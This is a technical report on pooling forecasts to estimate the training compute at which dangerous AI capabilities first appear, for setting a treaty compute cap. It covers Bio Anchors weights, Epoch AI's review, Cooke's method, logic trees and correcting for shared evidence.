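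Her evidence also differed from a record of safe runs, because the penalty covered four orders of magnitude that nobody had tried. Her argument that some company would already have paid for a model that cheap is reasonable for a technology worth trillions of dollars. It does not apply well to expert-level help with biological weapons, which no company is trying to sell.

In the running example, Cotra's schedule gives the anchor model a weight of 0.354 and leaves a 23.1% chance of onset below 10^27 FLOP, including a 6.7% chance below 10^26. A gradual penalty like this is better than a sharp cut-off for an analyst who is unsure how well developers tested their models, provided she can explain the penalty's slope.

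### Whether onset has already happened

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the company's new model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy for classifying dangerous capabilities. A model reaches this level if it can either find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and turn them into working attacks without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

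OpenAI based its judgment on tests and expert assessments. Astra found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and combined them into an attack that escaped the browser's protections and ran commands on the host computer. It also went from an ordinary user account to full control of a hardened operating system. These results are serious, but the condition refers to "many" systems, and one browser and one operating system are fewer than that. OpenAI also made the decision itself.

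If "dangerous capability" means cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, as in one item on California's list, then onset has probably happened, and the survival datum no longer holds for runs as large as Astra's. It may still hold for help with biological weapons or for change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. The analyst therefore needs to update the distribution for each capability separately, because the same training run can count as safe for one capability and as onset for another.

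The size of Astra's run is uncertain because OpenAI's announcement includes no compute figure. Apart from informal guesses, no compute estimate seems to be public for any closed frontier model of 2026. The largest known run is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, according to Epoch AI. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* reports a chip count from the head of Nvidia, and Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026) says training took 90 to 120 days. If we assume each chip sustained 10^15 FLOP/s, the total would be between about 8 × 10^26 and 10^27 FLOP.

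Other evidence points to a similar scale. *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025) gives that number as a monthly rate. With GPT-4 at the commonly estimated 2 × 10^25 FLOP, three or four months at such a site would allow a run of at least 1.2 to 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP. A forum post, *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, gives a guess of 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP for another 2026 model, Anthropic's Mythos 5. Epoch AI has inferred compute from benchmark scores for some models whose developers disclosed too little, but an analyst should not fill the gap with such figures. They already assume a relationship between compute and capability, so using them to estimate that relationship would be circular.

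Suppose Astra used 10^27 FLOP. Onset compute is then at most 10^27, and each source's marginal likelihood is Fₖ(27), the probability it gave to onset by that level. In the running example, this is 4.8% for the anchor model, 50% for the trend and 30.9% for the panel, so the weights become 0.056, 0.584 and 0.360. A single observed onset removes most of the anchor model's weight at once, whereas a safe run moves weight toward it slowly. The anchor model would still end up with about 6% of the weight if Astra had used 10^26.7 or 10^27.3 FLOP instead.

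The lower tail changes even more. The 5% point of the pool would be about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP if a run of 10^27 FLOP were safe, but about 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP, nearly 700 times lower, if that run showed the capability. Seeing the capability puts an upper limit on the estimate but no lower limit, since a smaller run might have been enough. An analyst who is sure that every run up to 10^26 FLOP with the same algorithms was safe could raise the lower figure to 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP.

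That would take a lot of confidence in the testing. On 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said only that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra. Even with full access to the model, it needed another 25 days of work to reach a conclusion. Smaller developers may test less thoroughly, and outsiders cannot test closed models in the same way.

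Part of the capability also exists outside the closed frontier models. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that in a controlled test, GLM 5.3, a model whose weights anyone can download, built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. The result falls short of OpenAI's Critical level because the model worked from patches that had not yet reached users, so the browser's developers already knew about the flaws. But it is a reason to keep some probability on onset well below the training compute of Astra's run.

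## Setting weights for model families by judgment

Bayesian model averaging starts from prior probabilities, and the evidence about onset compute has so far been too weak to outweigh them. In the running example, safe runs up to 10^26 FLOP moved the anchor model's weight only from 0.333 to 0.367. Most of a source's weight therefore comes from the analyst's judgment. She can open that judgment to criticism by treating each weight as a credence, the probability she gives to the source's assumptions being true. A credence of 20% means she regards odds of four to one against as fair, and a critic can ask for her reasons or propose another figure.

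### Families first, then members

Equal weights favour whichever approach has produced the most estimates. Suppose two more analysts publish trend extrapolations with the same distribution as the one in the running example. Weighting all five sources equally would raise the pooled probability of onset below 10^27 FLOP from 28.5% to 37.1%, although nobody has learned anything new about the danger.

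Two-level weighting prevents this. The analyst divides the weight among model families, then divides each family's share among its members:

weight of a source = weight of its family × its share within the family

If each family gets a third, each of the three trend extrapolations gets a ninth, and the pooled probability returns to 28.5%. The two steps also require different knowledge. Choosing between families means judging what determines the compute requirement, while choosing between two trend extrapolations mostly means judging whose data and curve are better.

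The analyst still has to decide which models belong in the same family. If she groups the trend and the panel together, because both rely heavily on current AI models, the anchor model gets half the weight and the other two get a quarter each. The probability of onset below 10^27 FLOP then falls to 22.6%. She should publish the grouping along with the weights, and check how much another reasonable grouping would change the result.

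### The weights in Bio Anchors

Cotra's 2020 report is a well-documented case of weights set by judgment, and its procedure is still useful although its figures are out of date. Cotra first assigned a cumulative probability of about 90% to the claim that the evolution anchor's compute, or less, would be enough, and about 80% to the same claim for the long-horizon anchor. She then gave the three anchors with the lowest compute requirements a combined 35% and the medium-horizon anchor 30%. That left 15% for the long-horizon anchor and 10% for the evolution anchor.

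| Hypothesis | Median requirement (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short-horizon network | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium-horizon network | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Long-horizon network | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% |
| None of these | above the evolution anchor | 10% |

The lifetime median includes Cotra's discount for low levels of compute, which raised it from 10^27. Epoch AI's guide instead puts the short- and long-horizon medians at 10^32 and 10^37, and swaps their weights. An analyst who copied the guide's figures would give the low end less probability than Cotra did.

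Cotra gave the lifetime anchor little weight for the same reasons she had raised its estimate and discounted its low end. She gave short horizons 20% of the weight because developers might be able to reward short steps that lead to long-term goals, or break long tasks into short ones. Several researchers also told her that learning to predict what comes next might account for most of the training compute.

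She considered medium horizons most likely. She expected a model trained on tasks lasting hours or days to do much more valuable work than one trained on tasks lasting seconds or minutes, and thought it plausible that shortcuts could shorten horizons of several months to that range. The long-horizon anchor was her "naive default", a cautious view that assumed a model about ten times the size of the brain and no shortcuts. She doubted that researchers could soon design a network as compact as the genome, but thought the genome might indicate how much of the training had to involve long tasks.

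The evolution anchor assumes that human-designed methods save very little computation compared with natural selection. Cotra put a 10% probability on requirements above that level, partly because AlphaStar's training used less computation than animal nervous systems performed in one second of evolution. She thought 25% was defensible but saw no case for 50% or more.

Cotra could see how someone might put the 80% figure closer to a third. If that person reduced the weights of the long-horizon anchor and the four anchors that require the least compute in proportion, the lifetime anchor would drop from 5% to about 2%. The lifetime anchor has little effect on the median but a large effect on the lower tail, because half of its original 5% weight, about 2.5 percentage points, falls below 10^28 FLOP.

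In a 2020 review, David Roodman objected to averaging the frameworks' distributions, according to the forum post *Roodman's thoughts on biological anchors*. He argued that the frameworks all measure the same quantity, so they ought to agree, and averaging ignores this. In principle, he said, one should multiply the distributions. He acknowledged that multiplying can put the answer in a gap between two distant estimates, and he used his objection mainly to argue for one framework that models evolution and individual learning together.

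Commenters replied that multiplying the anchors makes no sense because they are rival hypotheses. Their argument about the arithmetic is stronger, because Cotra defined each weight as the probability that the minimum compute requirement follows that anchor's distribution. Roodman's advice to look for an account that reconciles the anchors is still sensible, since a better model would reduce the need for weights.

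### The missing share below the anchors

The 10% for "none of these" covers only requirements above the evolution anchor. When Cotra converted compute into dates, she assumed such a high requirement would rule out transformative AI this century. She set aside no probability for a requirement below all the anchors. The lifetime anchor's wide distribution gives low levels some probability, but its weight limits this to a few per cent in total, and she truncated the anchors at 10^23 FLOP.

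This omission matters little for a forecast of dates, but it matters for a cap on training compute. Cotra expected spending on training to grow rapidly in the early 2020s, so requirements of 10^24 and 10^26 FLOP would both have meant arrival within a few years. A cap based on the higher requirement would be a hundred times larger than one based on the lower.

An analyst can add the missing share directly. If she gives probability s to onset at very low compute, outside all her sources, the cumulative probability at any higher level x becomes

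s + (1 − s) × F(x)

where F is the pool of her original sources. Suppose she adds 3% below 10^24 FLOP to the linear pool in the running example. The median falls by only about a fifth. The 5% point falls from 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to about 4.3 × 10^24, a drop of four fifths, because the new share has used up most of the tolerance. A share above all the sources has a much weaker effect on a cap. Adding 10% there would raise the 5% point by only about a fifth.

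There are good reasons to expect routes that need less compute than the anchors describe. Epoch AI's guide points out that training one giant model is an unusually brute-force approach, so the date estimated for it is a "soft upper bound" on when transformative AI arrives by any route. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, likewise defends the method in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*.

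In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), Cotra gave significant weight to a new anchor that scaled language models up to roughly the size of a brain. It used a horizon of about one second, whereas the short-horizon anchor had averaged 32 seconds. By her formula, this lowers the compute requirement by about 1.5 orders of magnitude, to around 10^29.5 FLOP. That is still above the lifetime anchor's median, so the new anchor doesn't fill the gap at the bottom, but the fact that she added it within two years is a reason not to treat any list of models as complete.

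### Epoch AI's two averages

Epoch AI faced a similar problem with dates in its 2023 review of AI forecasts. It separated forecasts based on explicit models from those based on people's overall judgment, and asked eight staff members to weight the forecasts in each group.

| Forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | Median | Average weight | Range of weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bio Anchors | 8% | 47% | 2052 | 0.50 | 0.14–0.83 |
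| Semi-informative priors | 6% | 11% | after 2100 | 0.28 | 0.08–0.50 |
| Phase transitions | 3% | 8% | after 2100 | 0.16 | 0.04–0.29 |
| Insights-based model | 4% | 8% | after 3000 | 0.03 | 0–0.15 |
| Whole brain emulation | 1% | 25% | 2064 | 0.03 | 0–0.07 |
| **Models, linear pool** | 8% | 27% | 2089 | | |
| Samotsvety | 28% | 60% | 2043 | 0.40 | 0.24–0.55 |
| Metaculus | 29% | 63% | 2039 | 0.23 | 0.14–0.40 |
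| Cotra, personal forecast | 15% | 60% | 2040 | 0.17 | 0.05–0.47 |
| Karnofsky | 24% | 44% | 2060 | 0.12 | 0.02–0.25 |
| AI Impacts survey, 2022 | 12% | 40% | 2059 | 0.08 | 0.01–0.18 |
| **Judgments, geometric mean of odds** | 25% | 57% | 2045 | | |

Semi-informative priors treat past research as a series of failed attempts and estimate the chance that the next one succeeds. The phase-transition model is based on how often economies have moved to much more productive ways of working. The insights-based model extrapolates the rate of important discoveries, and the brain-emulation model estimates when computers could simulate a human brain. Samotsvety is a team of forecasters with strong track records.

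Epoch AI asked its staff how likely each model's assumptions and method were to be essentially accurate, and how likely each forecaster or group was to be well calibrated. Its two pooling rules match Sevilla's advice to use a linear pool for models that start from different assumptions, and the geometric mean of odds for people who have already taken many considerations into account.

The distinction is sound, but Epoch AI lost information by rescaling both sets of weights to add up to one. Rescaling the model weights removed any probability a staff member had given to all five models being wrong. Metaculus and Samotsvety could both be well calibrated, so the rescaled weights on the judgments measure relative trust and are no longer probabilities.

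The staff differed mainly over whether to trust models of AI development, such as Bio Anchors, or broader historical patterns. Applying each person's weights to the probabilities in the table gives 41% by 2050 for the person who trusted Bio Anchors most and 16% for the person who trusted it least. The same weights give about 7% and 5% by 2030. These figures are close because weights only matter where the models disagree, and every model gave a low probability by 2030.

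Epoch AI warned that the aggregate dates were sensitive to the weights and "even more so to choice of aggregation methodology". The effect was smaller for the judgments, which disagreed less and had thinner tails. The printed figures only partly support this warning. Combining the models' 2050 probabilities by the geometric mean of odds gives 24%, and a plain weighted average gives 29%. That difference is much smaller than the one between 16% and 41%. The method matters more near the tails. Averaging the models' 10% dates gives about 2038, whereas Epoch AI's linear pool reached 10% in 2032.

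A plain weighted average of the models' probabilities for 2030 is about 6%. Epoch AI's pooled estimate is 8%, probably because Epoch AI fitted a gamma distribution to each forecast before pooling.

Epoch AI did not merge the two groups, whose medians are 44 years apart. That was reasonable for a review meant to describe existing forecasts, some of which overlap. But a treaty body that needs one cap must choose how much weight to give each group. Equal weights would average two probabilities that differ by a factor of three, giving about 16.5% by 2030.

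### How the forecasts aged

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective, argues that a median in the 2050s is no longer plausible and puts the current range of opinion between the late 2020s and the 2040s. Cotra had moved her estimate to about 2040 by 2022. The retrospective attributes most of the error to algorithmic progress. Cotra had assumed that efficiency would improve by about 30% a year, but later estimates put the gain at about 200%, which means it triples each year. When John Crox put Epoch AI's newer figures into an updated version of Cotra's model in 2025, the estimated date for AGI moved to 2030.

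No choice of weights would have corrected this error, because all the anchors shared it. If efficiency triples every year for six years, the compute requirement falls by almost three orders of magnitude. If this gain applied equally to every anchor, the short-horizon median would fall from 10^31 FLOP in 2020 to about 10^28 in 2026, and the lifetime median to about 10^25.

The retrospective also notes that removing every anchor except the medium-horizon network barely changes the forecast, because the high and low anchors cancel out. That is true of the central date, but a cap depends on the lower tail, and removing the lifetime and short-horizon anchors would eliminate most of it.

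Newer forecasts depend less on biology. According to *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), the AI Futures Project's model estimates the effective compute required for an "automated coder" from the length of coding tasks that AI can complete. An automated coder is an AI that the leading company would rather keep than its human software engineers. Task length is more direct evidence than a biological measure such as the number of neurons in a worm, but automating a company's programmers differs from the dangers a treaty would name.

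### Equal weights and Cooke's method

The simplest alternative to stated credences is to weight all the sources equally, as in the running example. Williams, Wilson and Wilson (2020), in *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF*, note that this avoids the uncertainty of assigning weights. It also prevents anyone from adjusting the weights to get the cap they want. However, equal weighting assumes that all the sources are equally reliable. In tests on groups of language models, *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) found that equal averaging was competitive when every model was strong, but fragile when the group included unreliable models. For onset compute, equal weights are a reasonable default within a family, where the sources resemble one another.

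Another option is to weight experts by their measured performance. In Cooke's Classical Model, each expert gives quantiles, commonly the 5%, 50% and 95% points, for the target question and a set of test questions. According to *World Health Organization Estimates of the Relative Contributions of Food*, the ideal test question has an answer that is unknown when the experts respond but becomes known later. The method then scores each expert on accuracy and informativeness.

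The accuracy score compares how often the answers fell between an expert's quantiles with how often they should have. The three quantiles divide the possible answers into four bands, with probabilities p of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%. If s is the share of the true answers that fell in each band, the mismatch is

I = Σ s × ln(s/p)

If the expert is accurate and the N test questions are independent, 2N × I approximately follows a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. The score is the probability that an accurate expert would show a mismatch at least as large as the one observed.

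Say that three experts each answer 20 questions:

| Answers in the four bands | Outside the 90% interval | Accuracy score |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 9, 9, 1 | 2 of 20 | 1 |
| 3, 7, 7, 3 | 6 of 20 | 0.10 |
| 5, 5, 5, 5 | 10 of 20 | 0.00014 |

The informativeness score rewards narrow distributions, but it changes slowly. *Evaluation of a Performance-Based Expert Elicitation* calls a twofold difference very noticeable. *Attribution of global foodborne disease to specific foods* explains that accuracy dominates because an expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores. Like other studies that use the method, it gives zero weight to experts whose accuracy falls below a threshold. In the invented panel above, the most accurate expert would get about 90% of the weight if all three were equally informative, so a treaty body would have to accept a lower tail that came mostly from one person.

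Performance weighting has a better record than most ways of setting weights. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) describes a comparison by Cooke and Goossens in which performance weights scored higher than equal weights in 44 of 45 cases, and higher than both equal weights and the best single expert in 27 of the 45. These are the method's most impressive figures but also its least reliable, because Cooke and Goossens judged the results with the same formula and questions they had used to set the weights.

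Eggstaff and colleagues ran a fairer test on 62 studies. They split each study's test questions into two parts in every possible way, set the weights on one part, and compared the performance-weighted and equally weighted pools on the other. In *A commentary on "how to interpret expert judgment assessments of twenty-first century sea-level rise"*, researchers who had used the method themselves to estimate sea-level rise present the results as strong support for performance weights. Even this test shows only that skill carries over to similar questions in the same study.

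A treaty body could use Cooke's method within its expert panel. *Quantifying uncertainty about future antimicrobial resistance* stresses that the test questions must be closely related to the target. For example, panel members could forecast the hacking scores of forthcoming open-weight models, or the compute at which such models will first reach a given score. Questions about closed models would be harder to resolve because their developers often withhold compute figures. Twenty scores from one generation of models would provide less evidence than twenty independent questions, since one advance could raise them all. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) proposes a correction for this dependence.

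The method cannot set the weights between model families, because anchor models don't predict hacking scores. Also, a panel member who forecasts next year's models well may have no special insight into a danger that arises only with several orders of magnitude more training compute.

### Logic trees

Seismologists have a similar difficulty when they estimate how strongly an earthquake might shake a site, because large earthquakes there are too rare to test rival models. They use a logic tree, in which each fork is an open question, such as how large an earthquake a fault can produce, and each branch is a possible answer. The branch weights at each fork add up to one, and multiplying the weights along a path gives the probability of that combination of answers. The final estimate is the weighted average over all paths, so a logic tree is a linear pool with weights at several levels.

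The expert panel could supply the weights for estimating onset compute instead of forming its own branch, as already suggested for the linear pool. In an invented example, the panel gives 55% to the trend continuing, 35% to the anchor model, and 10% to neither. Within the trend branch, it gives 60% to danger beginning at a test score of 60 and 40% to a score of 70. This split moves the trend's mean from 27 to 28.

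| Path | Weight | Chance of onset below 10^27 FLOP | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trend holds, danger begins at 60 | 0.55 × 0.6 = 0.33 | 50% | 16.5% |
| Trend holds, danger begins at 70 | 0.55 × 0.4 = 0.22 | 15.9% | 3.5% |
| Anchor model holds | 0.35 | 4.8% | 1.7% |
| Neither, onset below 10^25 FLOP | 0.05 | 100% | 5.0% |
| Neither, onset above 10^35 FLOP | 0.05 | 0% | 0% |
| Total | 1.00 | | 26.7% |

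The main advantage is that the panel must quantify assumptions that a fitted curve leaves implicit, including the score at which danger begins. The panel must also choose a low-side share. The branches at each fork must be mutually exclusive and cover every possibility, which is hard when two models could both be partly right.

A logic tree is nevertheless feasible now, and the panel could use Cooke's method to decide how much each member's branch weights should count. The branch below 10^25 FLOP needs the most scrutiny. At a tolerance of 5%, that branch uses up all of it, so the cap would depend on how the panel spread the 5% over lower levels of compute.

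## Shared evidence and double counting

An analyst who ignores the overlap between sources counts the same evidence twice, even if the sources are weighted carefully. Experts read the models, and models share inputs. Sources may also all start from the same prior, and several people may each update on the same safe training runs.

### Experts who have read the models

Epoch AI's review of AI forecasts includes Cotra's work among both the models and the judgments. Her Bio Anchors report has half the weight among the models, and her personal forecast, which Epoch AI notes she derived from the same model, has 17% of the weight among the judgments. Karnofsky's forecast also draws on several of the reviewed models. Epoch AI thought a large factor in the Samotsvety team's move to earlier dates was a shift from models based on broad historical patterns to models like Cotra's.

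An analyst who merged the two groups with equal weights would give Bio Anchors 25% of the total weight and Cotra's personal forecast another 8.5%. About a third of the total would then depend on one framework, before counting its influence on Karnofsky and Samotsvety.

Modellers and forecasters also read each other's drafts. In his 2023 *Takeoff speeds report*, which extends Cotra's model, Tom Davidson thanks Cotra, Karnofsky and the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo for feedback, and staff at Epoch AI for coding the model. Giving feedback doesn't imply agreement, but these people knew one another's arguments before they published.

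A panel's direct forecast can differ widely from a model's output, even when the model uses the panel's own inputs. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts answered questions about catastrophic risks. Rose Hadshar, working with the institute, entered their forecasts of algorithmic progress and training budgets into Epoch AI's Direct Approach model, which uses scaling laws to estimate the compute needed for transformative AI. The model gave a 53% chance of transformative AI by 2070 with the superforecasters' inputs and 65% with the experts' inputs. When asked directly, the superforecasters gave 3.75% and the experts 16%.

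Most of the inputs behind those model results were still Epoch AI's, so the results are not the forecasters' own views. The forecasters could not have read the model, because it appeared about seven months after the tournament closed. But some had used earlier work, and one team wrote in its summary that its higher spending estimates "follow Cotra".

An analyst who pooled the 53% and the 3.75% would be counting the superforecasters' views on budgets and algorithms twice, even though the two figures differ sharply. Disagreement between two sources therefore does not prove that they are independent.

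### Models with the same inputs

Cotra's and Davidson's models both underestimated algorithmic progress, at about 30% a year compared with a later figure of 200%, according to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*. After six years, a compute requirement based on the lower rate is too high by about 2.2 orders of magnitude. Averaging the two models, or pooling them by any other rule, leaves the whole error in place because both models contain it.

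Cotra based her rate mainly on the image-recognition study, which measured how much compute later models needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 system. She assumed slower progress than the study found, because researchers can optimize directly for a narrow benchmark but not for a transformative task. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, later research found that progress is slower on easy tasks such as matching AlexNet and faster at the frontier.

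The tournament's question about algorithmic progress used the same benchmark, and some teams extended the 44-fold gain that the study had found. The superforecasters' 90% range was equivalent to a yearly gain of 1.2 to 1.6 times, and the experts' to 1.4 to 1.7 times. Neither range includes the threefold gain at the frontier. The forecasters may have been right about image recognition, but an analyst who used their answers to check Cotra's rate would have been reassured by agreement between figures that had the same origin.

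Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research criticized Cotra's model for treating algorithmic efficiency as a single fixed value, which made the model overconfident. If every source fixes the same input, none of their distributions includes the uncertainty about that input, so the pooled distribution doesn't include it either.

### A prior in every source

Multiplicative pooling, the rule for sources with independent evidence, has to count their shared prior only once. If all n sources start from the same prior density p(x), the product of their densities contains it n times, so the analyst divides by n − 1 copies:

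f(x) = f₁(x) × f₂(x) × … × fₙ(x) ÷ [p(x)^(n−1) × Z]

As before, Z makes the total probability one.

Suppose three modellers have read the same anchor report and start from a normal prior with mean 30 and standard deviation 2. Each then finds independent evidence that alone would give a mean of 26 and a standard deviation of 2. Each modeller ends up with a mean of 28 and a standard deviation of 1.41.

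| How the analyst combines them | Mean | Standard deviation | 5% point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplies the densities and keeps all three priors | 28 | 0.82 | 4.5 × 10^26 FLOP |
| Multiplies the densities and counts the prior once | 27 | 1.00 | 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Takes the logarithmic pool | 28 | 1.41 | 4.7 × 10^25 FLOP |

The two extra copies of the prior raise the 5th percentile twentyfold. The logarithmic pool includes the prior only once, because its weights add up to one, but it gives each modeller's evidence only a third of the weight it should have. Its mean therefore stays too close to the prior.

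The correction is hard to apply because modellers rarely publish their priors separately from their conclusions. A treaty body could ask each source for the likelihood of its evidence under several possible danger thresholds, instead of a finished distribution, and then apply one prior itself.

### The same safe runs, twice

An analyst might update the pooled distribution on the safe training runs up to 10^26 FLOP even though every source's author has already accounted for them. If testing were perfect, this second update would change nothing, because the pooled distribution would already have no probability below 10^26 FLOP.

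Counting the same negative test results twice distorts the estimate when the tests are imperfect. If testers miss the capability half the time, the correct update halves the density below 10^26 FLOP, and a second update halves it again. In the running example, the linear pool's probability below 10^26 FLOP is 6.0% after one update and 3.1% after two. The second update also raises the 5th percentile from about 7 × 10^25 to 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP, although there is no new evidence.

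An analyst could easily count Cotra's discount for low levels of compute twice, because her published anchors already include it. Applying it again would cut the density at 10^25 FLOP to a quarter of its original level instead of half.

### How many sources are there really?

Most sources overlap only in part. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) showed that dependent sources are equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones.

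The simplest case has n sources whose estimates all have the same error variance, σ², and the same correlation r between any two errors. The average of their estimates has the variance

σ² × [1 + (n − 1)r] ÷ n

The average of m independent sources would have the variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the equivalent number of independent sources:

m = n ÷ [1 + (n − 1)r]

As n grows, m approaches 1/r, so there is a limit to what more sources of the same kind can add. The last column below is for three sources, each centred on 10^28 FLOP with a standard deviation of 2.

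| Error correlation | 3 sources count as | 10 sources count as | Limit | 5% point with 3 sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 10 | none | 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP |
| 0.2 | 2.14 | 3.57 | 5 | 5.7 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 0.5 | 1.50 | 1.82 | 2 | 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 0.8 | 1.15 | 1.22 | 1.25 | 8.7 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5.1 × 10^24 FLOP |

If the correlation is 0.8 but the analyst assumes independence, the 5th percentile of her estimate is almost fifteen times too high. She would put the probability of onset below 10^25 FLOP at 0.5% instead of 5.4%.

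The analyst can combine the estimates more accurately if she sees the evidence behind them. Suppose that 80% of each source's precision comes from one shared dataset and 20% from data of its own, which gives an error correlation of 0.8. If she has only the three estimates, together they are worth 1.15 independent sources. If she has the data, she can count the shared part once and the private parts three times, so they are worth 0.8 + 3 × 0.2, or 1.4 sources. With ten sources, the figures are 1.22 without the data and 2.8 with it. *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* (2017) explains that any weight on a forecast applies to its shared and private information alike, so no weighted average of the forecasts can count both correctly.

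Sources with different precisions behave less predictably. In the running example, the trend extrapolation has a standard deviation of 1 and the panel has 2. The table shows the most precise weighted average of the two means:

| Error correlation | Weight on trend | Weight on panel | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 27.20 | 0.89 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0 | 27.00 | 1.00 |
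| 0.8 | 1.33 | −0.33 | 26.67 | 0.89 |

If the panel's errors and the trend's errors have a correlation of 0.5, the panel adds nothing. At 0.8, the panel's weight is negative and the combined mean lies below both sources. This happens because the panel tends to err in the same direction as the trend, but by more, so a panel estimate above the trend suggests that the trend is also too high.

This is correct if the analyst knows the correlation exactly, but she never does. *Combining Probability Distributions from Dependent Information Sources* similarly found that the combined distribution is quite sensitive to how dependent the sources are. If she has no past errors to estimate the correlation from, it is safer not to use negative weights.

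### The effect on each pooling rule

If we treat all three sources in the running example as independent and use a flat prior, the combined estimate has a mean of 27.59 and a standard deviation of 0.86. Its 5% point is 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, about ten times higher than the logarithmic pool's, although the two have the same mean.

Entering a source twice affects the rules in different ways. The table shows the probability of onset below 10^25 FLOP, with equal weight on every entry:

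| Rule | Each source once | Panel twice | Trend twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 3.3% | 4.2% | 3.1% |
| Logarithmic pool | 4.0% | 4.6% | 3.6% |
| Multiplicative pool | 0.12% | 0.04% | 0.02% |

In the linear and logarithmic pools, duplicating a source reduces the weight on the others. The lower tail of the combined estimate grows if the duplicated source has a thick lower tail and shrinks if it has a thin one. In the multiplicative pool, the tail shrinks whichever of the two sources the analyst repeats, because the rule counts the copy as new evidence. Averaging therefore limits the error from double counting, though it can still shift the result toward the view with the most copies.

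### Matching the rule to the overlap

Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, simulated yes-or-no questions with two sources and a known relationship between them. They worked out the right rule for each relationship, then measured the loss from using a different one. The losses below are in bits of logarithmic score per question:

| Relationship between the reports | Average of probabilities | Geometric mean of odds | Multiplied odds |
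|---|---|---|---|
| Only one of two alternative cases applies | 0 | 0.002 | 0.085 |
| Independent evidence and a prior of 50% | 0.089 | 0.070 | 0 |
| Both sources state twice the log-odds they should | 0.015 | 0 | 0.118 |

After ten bets at even odds, a loss of 0.089 bits per bet would leave a bettor who used the average with only 54% as much money as one who multiplied the odds.

The geometric mean of odds is also exactly right when both sources report the same evidence. Its largest loss in the table is smaller than either other rule's, so it is a sensible choice when the relationship between the sources is unclear. But these scores are averages over many questions, so they are of little use for judging how the rules perform at probabilities as low as 1%.

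All three rules give the same answer on whether an event is more likely than not, so counting correct yes-or-no predictions would not show which rule is better. A cap depends on much lower probabilities, where the rules differ.

Partial overlap is the most relevant case for onset compute and the hardest to correct. Tammet and colleagues gave both sources a shared clue that was right 80% of the time, and gave each source its own clue that was right 75% of the time. They then looked for the best single factor for multiplying the log-odds. Even the best factor lost 0.044 bits per question.

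In this example, two sources share one clue and each also has a private clue. The shared clue multiplies the odds by 4, and each private clue multiplies them by 3. If the odds start even and all the clues favour "yes", each source reports odds of 12 to 1. The right combined odds are 4 × 3 × 3, or 36 to 1, but multiplying the reports gives 144 to 1 because it counts the shared clue twice.

Now suppose the shared clue favours "yes" and both private clues favour "no". Each source reports odds of 4 to 3, or 57%. The right odds are 4 to 9, or 31%, because the two private clues together outweigh the shared one. Averaging the reports gives 57%, and multiplying their odds gives 64%. Scaling the combined log odds by any positive factor still leaves the answer above 50%.

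An analyst who knows about the shared clue can multiply the reported odds and divide by 4, which gives the right answer both times. Shared evidence then works exactly like a shared prior. Finding out what the sources share is the difficult part, and Tammet and colleagues assumed the analyst already knew.

### Extremizing

Averaging log-odds is too cautious when people hold independent evidence. Extremizing corrects this by multiplying the average by a factor greater than 1, which moves the pooled probability toward 0 or 1. If the evidence is independent and the prior was 50%, the right factor is the number of people, which is equivalent to multiplying their odds together. If they all hold the same evidence, the right factor is 1.

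Extremizing improved the forecasts in the tournament data that Satopää and colleagues analysed. Those forecasters could each find different news stories, and they may also have been underconfident. The sources on onset compute, however, rely on the same small literature, and trend extrapolations already tend to be too narrow.

Extremizing would also be harmful if it were wrong. In the running example, the geometric mean of odds gives an 8.6% probability of onset below 10^26 FLOP. Extremizing by a factor of 1.5 lowers this to 2.8% and raises the compute at which the probability reaches 5% from about 3.4 × 10^25 to 2.2 × 10^26 FLOP. A treaty body should not extremize unless it can show that its sources have substantial evidence of their own.

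### Asking the panel differently

Weighting by family of methods prevents several similar trend extrapolations from dominating a pool. It does not help when methods from different families share evidence, for example when a panel's experts have read the anchor models or when a panel and an anchor model use the same efficiency data.

A treaty body can reduce that overlap by asking panel members for their estimates before showing them the models, then asking again afterwards. The first answers are better to pool with the models, and the change between rounds indicates how much the models influenced the panel. The first answers will still reflect what the experts have already read, and the most knowledgeable experts will have read the most. To limit this, the panel could include some people from neighbouring fields, such as computer security or biology, who understand the danger but do not know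 the forecasting literature.

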